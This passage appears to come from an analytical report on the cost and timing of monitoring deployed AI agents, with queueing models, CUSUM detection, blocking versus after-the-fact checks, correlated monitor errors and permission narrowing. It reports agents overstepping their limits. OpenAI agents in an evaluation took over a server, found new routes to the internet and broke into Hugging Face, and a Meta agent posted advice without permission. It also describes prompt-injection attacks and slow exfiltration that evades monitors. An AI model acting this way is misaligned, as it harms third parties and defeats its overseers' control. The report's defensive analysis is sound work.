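The assumed 20 minutes per session is at the low end of what researchers report. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing models that judge agents, people checked errors that a model had flagged. They took about 20 minutes per trace on a customer-service benchmark and 30 minutes on one that involved code. For *TRAIL* (2025), people searched for errors themselves, which took 30 minutes per trace for general assistant tasks and 40 for software tasks. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes and changed around 5% of the steps that the researchers rechecked.

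At $60 an hour, a single reading would cost between $20 and $40, and a fully checked one about $120. A reviewer who only decides whether a session was harmful could be faster than researchers, who have to classify each error and record the evidence for it. But review could also take longer, because real sessions can be much longer than benchmark tasks and the reviewer may need to find out what the user wanted.

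A reviewer who reads for 120 hours a month can review 360 sessions at 20 minutes each, or 180 at 40 minutes. Reading all 10,000 sessions in the example within a month would take 28 to 56 full-time reviewers. The 30,000 clean reviews needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 would take one person about seven years, even at the faster pace.

Companies are also producing more work for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

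| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number without such comments quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but a company that counted these approvals as full reviews would overestimate how much its staff were checking.

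The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that reversals miss many defects and are only a short-term measure. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on AI tools, so others may see a smaller increase in volume. The study also examines code review before merging, which is a different task from reading a sample of agents' sessions, though both need the same kind of skilled attention.

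Sampled review scales better in one respect, because the company decides how many sessions to read. If the example company's sessions tripled and its reviewers still read 100 a month, they would estimate the rate of harm as precisely as before. But without a blocking check, they would still find only 0.35 harmful sessions a month, out of 150 instead of 50.

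## How much does late detection cost?

The cost of late detection depends on how quickly the loss grows after the harmful action. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, finding out after a minute is no better than after a month. An expensive computing job left running by mistake, however, adds to the bill every day until someone stops it. In the incidents that companies have described publicly, some of the worst delays came after the first alert, while people worked out what it meant.

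### Losses that finish at once and losses that grow

After a delay of t, the avertable share (the part of the loss that a flag can still prevent) is

a(t) = 1 − (loss that nobody can undo by time t) / (total loss if nobody ever responds)

The table shows the share for five kinds of harm that a company finds only after the action. The figures follow from assumptions about how each loss grows.

| Harm | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
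|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list emailed to a stranger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Files deleted, with a backup kept for just under a week | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Password posted publicly | 71% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Private folder left open to outsiders | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing job left running | 99.7% | 99% | 86% | 0% |

The email does all its damage as soon as it arrives. The backup recovers 70% of the value of the deleted files, whether somebody restores it after a minute or after five days. Attackers exploit the password quickly, so the damage that can still be prevented halves every hour. The open folder does steady damage for a day, and the computing job wastes money at a constant rate for a week.

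Faster detection saves money only when the share of the loss that can still be prevented is falling. For the deleted files, a better backup would help more than a faster monitor. For the password, responding after 30 minutes instead of two hours saves 46% of the loss, or about $1,800 if the total loss is $4,000.

Some actions are hard to place in such a table because whether they can be reversed depends on another company. Partnership on AI describes actions taken through third-party interfaces as conditionally reversible. For example, if a payment provider allowed cancellation for an hour, the avertable share would drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero when the hour ended.

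Detecting a failure promptly doesn't guarantee recovery either. Dubey tested software that responds to a flag before the agent delivers its answer, by returning the run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and letting it continue from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled the agent's output. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

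### Where the time goes

The delay between a harmful action and a remedy has four parts: waiting for a check to start, running the check, waiting for a person, and responding. Suppose a company checks each session when it ends. Sessions last 40 minutes, and harmful calls are equally likely at any point, so on average 20 minutes pass before the check starts. A model reads the session in one minute. The alert then takes 30 minutes to get through a reviewer's queue, and changing a password or closing a folder takes another 10. The total is 61 minutes. (All these figures are assumptions.)

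Cutting the model's reading time from a minute to a second would reduce the total delay by less than 2%, while checking each call as it happens would reduce it by nearly a third. If the company instead ran its checks once a night, the average wait for a check would be 12 hours, and shortening the other three parts of the delay would make little difference.

Reviewers' working hours can add even more delay. If agents run around the clock but reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, an alert that arrives at a random time waits an average of about 15 hours for a reviewer. An alert from early Friday evening waits more than two and a half days. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began on a Saturday.

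### The reviewer's queue

Even during working hours, alerts pile up sooner than most managers would expect. Suppose a reviewer takes an average of five minutes per alert and can therefore handle μ = 12 an hour, while λ alerts arrive each hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average number of alerts waiting or under review is λ/(μ − λ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time that each alert spends in the system:

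W = 1/(μ − λ)

| Alerts per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time in the system | 95% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 3 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 6 hours |

Going from 10 to 11.5 alerts an hour increases the work by 15% but quadruples the delay. The reviewer can't use idle minutes to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet, so a run of slow cases or a burst of alerts creates a backlog, and a reviewer with little spare time takes hours to clear it.

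For the leaked password, the average avertable share of the loss would fall from about 74% to 42%. (The 74% differs slightly from the table's figure for 30 minutes because some alerts finish sooner than average and others much later.) On a $4,000 loss, that drop costs about $1,300 per correct alert.

The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times average five minutes but vary widely, and that one reviewer handles alerts in order without breaks. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the average at 10 alerts an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. But alerts about agents probably don't arrive independently. One badly worded instruction can trigger the same alert in dozens of sessions at once, which makes the queue longer than the model predicts.

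The last column of the table shows the cost of guaranteeing a response time. OpenAI, for example, sends the more serious alerts about its internal coding agents to people within 30 minutes. A single reviewer could finish 95% of alerts in that time only if they received no more than six an hour. The reviewer would be idle half the time, so each alert would cost $10 in wages (at $60 an hour) instead of the $5 it would cost with no idle time.

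If the example deployment's 4,040 monthly flags all arrive during 160 working hours, reviewers receive about 25 an hour. Two reviewers can handle only 24 an hour, so the backlog would grow for as long as the agents kept running. With three reviewers sharing one queue, the average time from a flag to the end of its review would be about eight minutes.

Sorting alerts by urgency is cheaper than hiring. Suppose 11 alerts arrive each hour and one in ten is urgent. If the reviewer always takes urgent alerts next, the average time for urgent alerts falls from 60 minutes to 10, while the average for the others rises only to about 66. Alerts about passwords and open folders should go in the urgent group. An alert about a customer list that has already gone to a stranger can wait, however serious, unless the agent might send another.

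### How early can a monitor recognise harm?

None of this helps if the monitor flags the harm only after it is over. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether a monitor's first flag falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the overall goal.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 synthetic sessions. In 1,164 of them, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in half of those, the user also mixes in ordinary requests. Another 2,828 contain a prompt injection, which the agent obeys about two-thirds of the time. In the rest, the session is harmless or the agent refuses partway through.

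Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The next table covers four of them, all running on the small model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with false alarms in at most 10% of harmless sessions. "In window" is the share of all harmful sessions in which the first flag came at the right time.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up requests: flagged | In window | Prompt injections: flagged | In window |
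|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out by a separate model call | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The last two monitors are excellent by the usual measure, area under the ROC curve, with both scoring 0.95 on split-up requests and about 0.99 on prompt injections. Yet on split-up requests, even the best of the four monitors placed its first flag in the window only half the time. These timing figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate harmless sessions, the best monitor's rate fell from 50% to 38%.

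These results are better than they look for a company worried about late detection, though, because almost all the badly timed flags came early, and an early flag can still stop the attack. With the threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor that used quotes flagged 52% of the split-up attacks before the window and 2% after it, and missed 8%.

The burden of early flags falls on people who weren't about to cause harm. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email that the agent had not yet committed to sending. Many companies would be glad to stop an agent at that point. But in sessions where the agent was about to refuse its first harmful step, monitors that judge actions still raised a flag 28–48% of the time on most models. A reviewer would have to deal with each of those flags, even though the agent was about to refuse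 anyway.

The exact timing figures depend on uncertain labels. Gemma wrote all the agents' new messages, and Claude Opus 5 labelled where the harm began in the split-up attacks. A model from a different company labelled 40 of the same sessions and chose the same message in only 27. If the window opened four messages earlier, the best monitor's score would rise from 50% to 63%.

The length of the window also limits how far apart a company can space its checks. For split-up requests, the median window is 10 messages long, so a check at every tenth message would usually fall inside it. For prompt injections, the median is two messages, because the agent reads the planted instruction, announces what it will do and does it. A check at every tenth message would fall inside only about one in five of those windows. Checking less often saves money on slow attacks, but with prompt injections the monitor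 would mostly report the action after it happened instead of blocking it.

### When the evidence builds up slowly

An agent's behaviour can change without any single action being suspicious enough to flag. The agent might repeat failed calls more often, or request slightly more customer records than its tasks need. In statistics, detecting such a shift as soon as possible is called quickest change detection. E. S. Page proposed the standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

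After each action x, the monitor compares two probabilities: p₁(x), the chance of seeing that action if the agent has gone wrong, and p₀(x), the chance of seeing it if the agent is behaving normally. It adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)])

Normal actions push the total down and suspicious ones push it up, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, a thousand normal actions would push the total so far down that it would take a long run of suspicious ones to trigger an alarm.

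If the company sets h to ln γ, the average gap between false alarms is at least γ actions. Once the agent goes wrong, the total rises by an average of D per action, so the alarm comes after roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D

D is the average evidence per action in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than this.

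At 0.1 nats of evidence per action, the odds that the agent has gone wrong typically rise by about 10% with each action. If the company accepts one false alarm in 10,000 actions, the detection delay is about 92 actions. If it accepts only one in a million, the delay is about 138 actions, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. With 1 nat per action, the delays would be about 9 and 14 actions, so better evidence shortens the delay far more than a looser threshold does.

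At a million calls a month, the stricter setting reduces false alarms from 100 a month to one. At $5 per false alarm, that saves $495 a month. But the stricter setting also allows about 46 more bad actions each time an agent goes wrong, or 2,300 a month if that happens 50 times. It therefore saves money overall only if each extra action adds less than about 21 cents to the loss. A job that wastes a few cents of computing per step is below that limit, but an agent that copies a customer's record at every step is almost certainly above it.

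The method takes time to detect a failure, and many runs end too soon. In the example deployment, a session has only 100 calls, so a monitor that needs 92 of them would catch an agent only if it went wrong almost at the start. Dubey's telemetry monitor, which uses a version of CUSUM, shows the same weakness on a benchmark built by other researchers. Of the 771 failed runs there, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the failures that continued for at least nine steps, compared with 17% for a simpler monitor without memory. But only 7% of failures lasted that long, so it caught under 5% overall at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

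The formula also assumes that actions are independent and that the company knows what misbehaviour looks like. Dubey's monitor has information only about normal behaviour, so it can't be expected to do as well as the theory allows.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can take records more slowly. When the change in an agent's behaviour is small, the evidence per action tends to be proportional to the square of the change. An attacker who takes half as many records per action would then produce a quarter of the evidence per action, have four times as long before the alarm, and take twice as many records in total. A fixed daily limit on how many records an agent can read would contain this kind of attack better than a more sensitive monitor.

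### Delays in real incidents

Published accounts of incidents give dates for some of these delays, though rarely for every part.

| Case | Delay | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's routine monitoring of internal coding agents, as described in March 2026 | More serious alerts reach a person within 30 minutes | No real session triggered an alert at the highest severity in five months |
| Advice from an AI agent at Meta, March 2026 | Over two hours | Unauthorised engineers could see company and user data |
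| Compromise of a software server at OpenAI, from 26 June 2026 | One day to the first alert, nine days until OpenAI took the server offline | Agents had administrator-level control, and the server failed |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Eight days until OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, nine until it made the connection | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories |
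| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, from April 2026 | About three months or more between the earliest cases and disclosure on 30 July | Models breached three organisations |

In the Meta incident, a check on the agent's actions might have caught little, because the agent's only action was a forum post. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing The Information, reports that an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without permission, and the engineer who followed its flawed advice exposed the data. Meta classed the incident at its second-highest level of severity.

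OpenAI's technical report describes an incident in which the first alert came quickly but the response was slow. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took control of an internal server that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigators traced the activity to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access until the server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

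By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet, and on 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face. The response to the first compromise had closed particular routes but had not removed the agents' reason to look for new ones. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was, although an internal team had seen signs of it in late May. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

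OpenAI is the only source for much of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, so their independent investigation doesn't cover how staff handled the June alert.

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it had been affected. According to the same timeline, OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had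 already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. By then, OpenAI's detection could prevent little of the loss at Hugging Face. It still mattered for OpenAI's own systems, where the agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Agents also take many actions during a short delay. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count as 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. At that rate, the agents would take about 80 actions in the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for a serious alert to reach a person. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to a shorter period, so the pace may have been higher at times.

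The detection delay is least certain for Anthropic's evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the evaluations dated back to April, but the time until disclosure includes Anthropic's investigation, so it is longer than the detection delay.

### When is it worth making the agent wait?

A blocking check avoids all these delays but makes the agent wait at every call. Suppose a company can run the same check either before each call or afterwards, with the same recall and at the same price. Blocking saves the part of the loss that a later flag could no longer avert, which is worth πrL(1 − a) per call on average. If it adds d seconds to each call and each second costs w, it is worthwhile as long as

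wd < πrL(1 − a)

The longest delay worth paying for is therefore

d* = πrL(1 − a) / w

In the example deployment, πrL is $0.16 per call. The table shows d* for the five kinds of harm, assuming that somebody responds to an after-the-fact flag in 30 minutes and that every harmful call causes the kind of harm shown. A waiting developer costs $60 an hour, and an agent working alone is assumed to cost $3 an hour in delayed results.

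| Harm | Longest delay per call, developer waiting | Longest delay per call, agent working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list emailed to a stranger | 9.6 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| Files deleted, with a backup | 2.9 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Password posted publicly | 2.8 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Private folder left open | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Computing job left running | 0.03 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

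A one-second check is worth the wait for the first three kinds of harm, even when a developer is watching. For the open folder, it is worth the wait only when the agent works alone, and for the computing job it never is. These results also depend on the 30-minute response time. If nobody would respond until the next morning, the avertable share for the open folder might be only 40%, and the longest worthwhile delay with a developer waiting would rise from 0.2 seconds to nearly 6.

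The company can choose which calls to delay. If all the harmful calls are among the 2% that send, delete or pay for something, the base rate in that group is 50 times as high, which justifies a delay 50 times as long. For the emailed customer list, that is eight minutes per call with a developer waiting. This makes a slow, careful check easy to justify for that group, though it would be almost impossible to justify on the other 98% of calls.

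A later check may also have better recall, because it can read the whole session and see what each action did. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful calls, compared with 80% for the blocking check. It then prevents more loss whenever the avertable share is above 84%, even if the blocking check takes no time. With a response in 30 minutes, the avertable share is above 84% for the open folder and the computing job but not for the other three. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that lower latency could eventually allow OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor to check actions before they happen. For losses that grow slowly, OpenAI would gain little from this change unless the monitor kept its recall without seeing how the session ended.

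False alarms change the comparison only slightly. In the example, a mistaken block costs $0.25, plus an average of $2.50 for tasks that the agent abandons, while a mistaken after-the-fact flag costs $5 if a person has to decide whether to undo something. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, blocking saves about $0.009 per call compared with flagging, enough to offset the cost of roughly half a second of additional waiting.

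For some actions, the company can delay the effect without delaying the agent. Software can queue an outgoing email, let the agent carry on, and send the email once it passes a check. If the check flags the email, it stays in the queue until a person decides whether to send it. Similarly, deleted files can go to a recycle bin, and payments can wait for an hourly batch. A check that takes a minute then adds almost no waiting time and still prevents the whole loss. This doesn't work when the agent needs the result before it can continue, as it does with most database queries and shell commands.

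## Which mechanisms should a deployer combine on a fixed budget?

In the example deployment, the company should first pay to remove permissions its agents don't need, keep a log, and run a blocking check on every call. A second monitor prevents much less harm than it would alone, because the first has already stopped most of the harm and the two tend to miss the same cases.

### The mechanisms side by side

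The table applies the net-benefit formula to each mechanism as if the company used no others. As before, the deployment makes a million calls a month in 10,000 sessions, including 50 harmful calls that cost $4,000 each. Every figure is an assumption except the 13.6% recall, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

| Mechanism | Assumptions | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit per month |
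|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check on every call | Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 0.4%, $0.002 per check, $0.25 per flag | $160,000 | $3,010 | $157,000 |
| Approval gate on every call | 10 seconds each at $60 an hour, recall 13.6% (measured) | $27,200 | $166,700 | −$139,000 |
| Gate on the riskiest 1% of calls | These hold 80% of the harm, one minute each, recall 50% | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
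| Same gate, less attentive people | Recall 13.6% (measured) | $21,800 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| After-the-fact check on whole sessions | $0.20 per session, recall 90%, false-alarm rate 0.5%, $20 per alert, avertable share 40% | $72,000 | $3,900 | $68,000 |
| Action log | People notice half of the harm anyway, the log saves $1,000 each time and $5,000 a month on serious incidents | $30,000 | $570 | $29,000 |
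| Sampled review of 100 sessions | $20 each, recall 70%, avertable share 20% | $280 | $2,000 | −$1,700 |

The after-the-fact check finds more harmful calls than the blocking check (45 versus 40) but prevents less than half as much loss, because 60% of the damage can't be undone by the time somebody responds.

The gate on every call would break even only if harmful calls cost the company about $1.2 million a month, six times the assumed amount. The gate on the riskiest 1% looks much better, but the $70,000 estimate is probably too optimistic. Only one in 250 of the calls this gate covers is harmful, and people stopped half or more of harmful requests only in experiments where such requests were common. Until a company has tested its own reviewers, it should expect a figure closer to $12,000.

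Sampled review costs more than it saves by catching harm, but it provides data for estimating the other figures in the table, such as the 80% of harm attributed to the riskiest 1% of calls.

### What a second mechanism adds

The blocking check leaves 10 harmful calls a month. The next table shows what another mechanism would add. It assumes that the after-the-fact check ignores calls already blocked, and that 8 of the remaining 10 are among the riskiest 1%.

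| Added to the blocking check | Remaining harmful calls caught | Added net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact check, if its misses are unrelated to the blocking check's | 9 | $11,000 |
| After-the-fact check, if it catches half of what the blocking check misses | 5 | $5,000 |
| Gate on the riskiest 1%, recall 50% | 4 | $6,000 |
| Gate on the riskiest 1%, recall 5% | 0.4 | −$8,300 |

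The 5% in the last row is roughly the share of the classifier's misses that Anthropic's testers refused. At that recall, the gate costs about $24,000 for each extra harmful call it stops.

The after-the-fact check is worth $68,000 a month alone but only $5,000 to $11,000 when added to the blocking check. If the company already had the after-the-fact check, the blocking check would add $94,000 to $100,000 a month, compared with the $157,000 it is worth alone.

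### Why monitors miss the same cases

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether miss rates multiply this way, using 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. The monitors were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models.

Two of the models each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and 29 of those actions were the same. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 6 in common. The second model therefore caught only about half of what the first missed, which is the reason for the $5,000 estimate above. The rules missed 75 actions but shared only 7 of those misses with one of the models, about as many as the 8 expected if the misses were unrelated.

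Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of harmful actions that every monitor misses, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two models together came to 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one model came to 2.1. Using a model from a different company made little difference, as pairs that included a DeepSeek model came to about 1.3 layers, roughly the same as pairs of Anthropic models.

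A monitor's accuracy when used alone poorly predicted how much it added to a combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but they added no catches to any combination of three language models. The results also depended on whether escalating an action to a person counted as a catch. One model missed 1.4% of harmful actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. A company whose reviewers approve most of what they see should use the higher figure.

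These results favour combining rules with models, but they don't guarantee that the two will make independent errors. The actions came from the same project as the rules, and nobody was trying to evade the rules. The basic rules weren't written for cloud actions and missed 53% of them. On code from another team's benchmark, combining rules with a model gave only about half the benefit that independent errors would have given. An attacker who knew the rules could also word a command to avoid them.

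Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any monitor. Yang could not determine how much, and the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Similarities between language models may also contribute. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from three companies made similar forecasting errors, and suggested overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes.

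*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while guessing would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Upgrading two monitors to more accurate models could therefore reduce each one's misses but make the remaining misses overlap more.

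Adding more models to a panel has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to this many independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

A panel of nine models with a correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On two of the three datasets, the best single model beat the panel's majority vote.

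*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models together counted as 3.5 independent votes overall and 2.9 on a safety dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, the correlation between models was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, two models from the same family would count as 1.3 independent votes and two from different families as 1.5, so choosing a second model from a different family is better, but only slightly.

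A different kind of program can still make the same mistakes as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a cheap classifier that outputs only probabilities, with three language models at grading text. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

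Giving the monitors different information is a more promising way to reduce the overlap. Anthropic considers auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, complementary to a monitor that does, because the classifier can still catch a harmful action when the reasoning hides the plan. But if both read the same vague request, both may wrongly classify an action as authorized by the user, which is the classifier's most common error.

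None of these studies compared a blocking check with an after-the-fact check that sees the rest of the session, so the true overlap could be above or below half. A company can estimate it by running both checks on the same planted attacks. If the blocking check missed 20 attacks and the after-the-fact check caught 10 of those, the company could conclude only that the after-the-fact check catches between 30% and 70% of the blocking check's misses, but that is enough to rule out near-independence.

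### When the ranking changes

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and gives each mechanism's monthly net benefit on its own.

| Change | Blocking check | Gate on riskiest 1%, recall 50% | After-the-fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $157,000 | $70,000 | $68,000 |
| 5 harmful calls a month instead of 50 | $13,000 | −$2,000 | $4,000 |
| $40,000 loss per harmful call | $1,597,000 | $790,000 | $716,000 |
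| Recall of every mechanism halved | $77,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Slower response, avertable share 10% | $157,000 | $70,000 | $14,000 |
| Faster response, avertable share 90% | $157,000 | $70,000 | $158,000 |
| Blocking check disrupts work | $130,000 | $70,000 | $68,000 |
| Blocking check disrupts work, 5 harmful calls | −$14,000 | −$2,000 | $4,000 |

The "disrupts work" rows include two costs from earlier in the example: developers' one-second wait per call and the tasks that agents abandon after false alarms. Together they total about $26,700 a month, almost nine times the check's invoiced cost. With these costs included, the after-the-fact check is the better choice when there are fewer than about 15 harmful calls a month. A company with rare harm and busy developers could therefore lose money on a blocking check despite its low invoiced cost.

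If the blocking check causes no such disruption, it does better than both the gate and the after-the-fact check unless its recall falls below about 36%. The after-the-fact check also does better when people can still prevent more than about 89% of the loss, as they usually can with a computing job left running.

The gate and the after-the-fact check are nearly tied. The gate is better only if reviewers catch more than about 49% of the harmful calls they see, which they probably won't. At a loss of $40,000 per harmful call, the value of all three mechanisms rises roughly in proportion, and their order stays the same.

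The company can use sampled review to find out which row applies to it. Over a year with no blocking check in place, reviewing 1,200 randomly chosen sessions would find about four harmful ones if there are 50 a month, and most likely none if there are five. This estimate is too imprecise to put in a budget, but the company could usually use it to judge whether the check was worth the disruption.

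### Sandboxes and narrower permissions

The company could also spend the money on making harmful actions impossible, for example with a sandbox that isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the system. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

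Suppose a sandbox prevents 45 of the 50 harmful calls and takes 80 hours of engineering a month, which costs $4,800. It also makes 5% of sessions fail, which costs another $25,000 in lost work at $50 a session. The net benefit is about $150,000, slightly less than the blocking check's. If only 2% of sessions failed, the net benefit would be about $165,000, and the sandbox would be the better purchase. All these figures are assumptions. Lost work costs more than engineering in both cases, so a sandbox is much better suited to agents that do repetitive work with a few known tools than to general assistants.

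Narrower permissions are usually cheaper because they remove only access that the agents rarely use. Suppose half of the harmful calls rely on such access, for example to a production database that a website project doesn't need. Removing it takes an engineer one day a month ($480), and staff make 50 requests a month for temporary access, which cost $10 each. The company would save $100,000 for $980.

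Even with the blocking check in place, narrower permissions would prevent 5 of the remaining 10 harmful calls and add about $19,000 a month. The after-the-fact check would add less, even if its misses were unrelated to the blocking check's. Removing a permission works whether or not anyone can recognise the harm, so there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same cases as a language model.

Reid and colleagues recommend several ways to narrow what agents can do:

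- Use a fixed workflow instead of an agent if the task doesn't need one.
- Give agents placeholders instead of customers' details, and have separate software insert the real data after checking that the agent may use it.
- When one agent passes work to another, pass on only the permissions that the particular task requires.

These limits can fail too, as the isolation of OpenAI's evaluation did in July 2026. Permissions also tend to accumulate as staff grant exceptions and forget to withdraw them. A company should therefore still log and check what its agents do, but spend less on monitoring actions they can no longer take.

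### Where to place a limited number of checks

When several agents work together, the company also has to decide whose output to examine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapted a method that manufacturers use to decide where on a production line to put sensors. They divide a run into stages, such as searching the web, analysing the results and writing the answer, and model how an error at one stage affects the next:

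xₖ = Fxₖ₋₁ + Buₖ + Hzₖ + noise

Here x is a numerical summary of the work after stage k, u is the information supplied to that stage, and z is any fault introduced there. F describes how much of an earlier error carries over, and B and H describe how new information and new faults affect the work. The researchers estimate the normal pattern from runs without faults.

The method then chooses a limited set of stages, S, that maximises

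log det(Σ Iₛ + ηI)

Iₛ measures how much the output of stage s reveals about each possible fault. The sum covers the stages in S, and ηI is a small constant matrix that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant is large only if the chosen outputs together reveal every kind of fault.

Suppose outputs A and B each provide 10 units of information about bad search results and none about coding mistakes, while C provides 5 units about coding mistakes only. With η set to 1, A and B together score ln(21 × 1), or about 3.0, while A and C score ln(11 × 6), or about 4.2. The method chooses A and C, even though C provides the least information, because B only repeats what A reveals. The same reasoning favours combining monitors that make different mistakes.

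On Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web and write code, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. On BFCL, a set of tasks in which a single agent calls tools, the method needed broader coverage. More observation wasn't always better, since hiding the output of either of two agents improved the results on a third dataset.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the method located the source of a failure in a completed run, not how well it detected harm. Even with every stage observed, it picked the right step only 39% of the time on Magentic-One and 38% on BFCL, so a method could match full observation and still usually pick the wrong step. The datasets were also small, with 94 and 164 runs. The results are a reason to test whether some checks are redundant, but they are too weak to justify leaving 90% of a company's agent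 payments unchecked.

### Matching monitoring to the action

Partnership on AI proposes scaling failure detection according to the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Handling sensitive data, creating legal liability and affecting someone's health are high-stakes, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. An agent that chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and makes long plans needs more monitoring than one that follows a predefined workflow.

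These factors correspond fairly closely to the net-benefit formula. The stakes are the loss from a harmful call. Reversibility determines the avertable share, and so whether a check has to block the action or can run afterwards. Affordances affect how often the agent causes harm and how hard that harm is to recognise. The proposal's summary gives no weights, so companies have to supply their own.

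The formula multiplies these factors, so a company shouldn't add up scores for them. A meeting invitation can't be undone once the agent sends it, but the stakes are so low that it rarely justifies more than a simple rule. The table applies the three factors to some of the example company's actions. The last column is a suggestion based on the earlier calculations.

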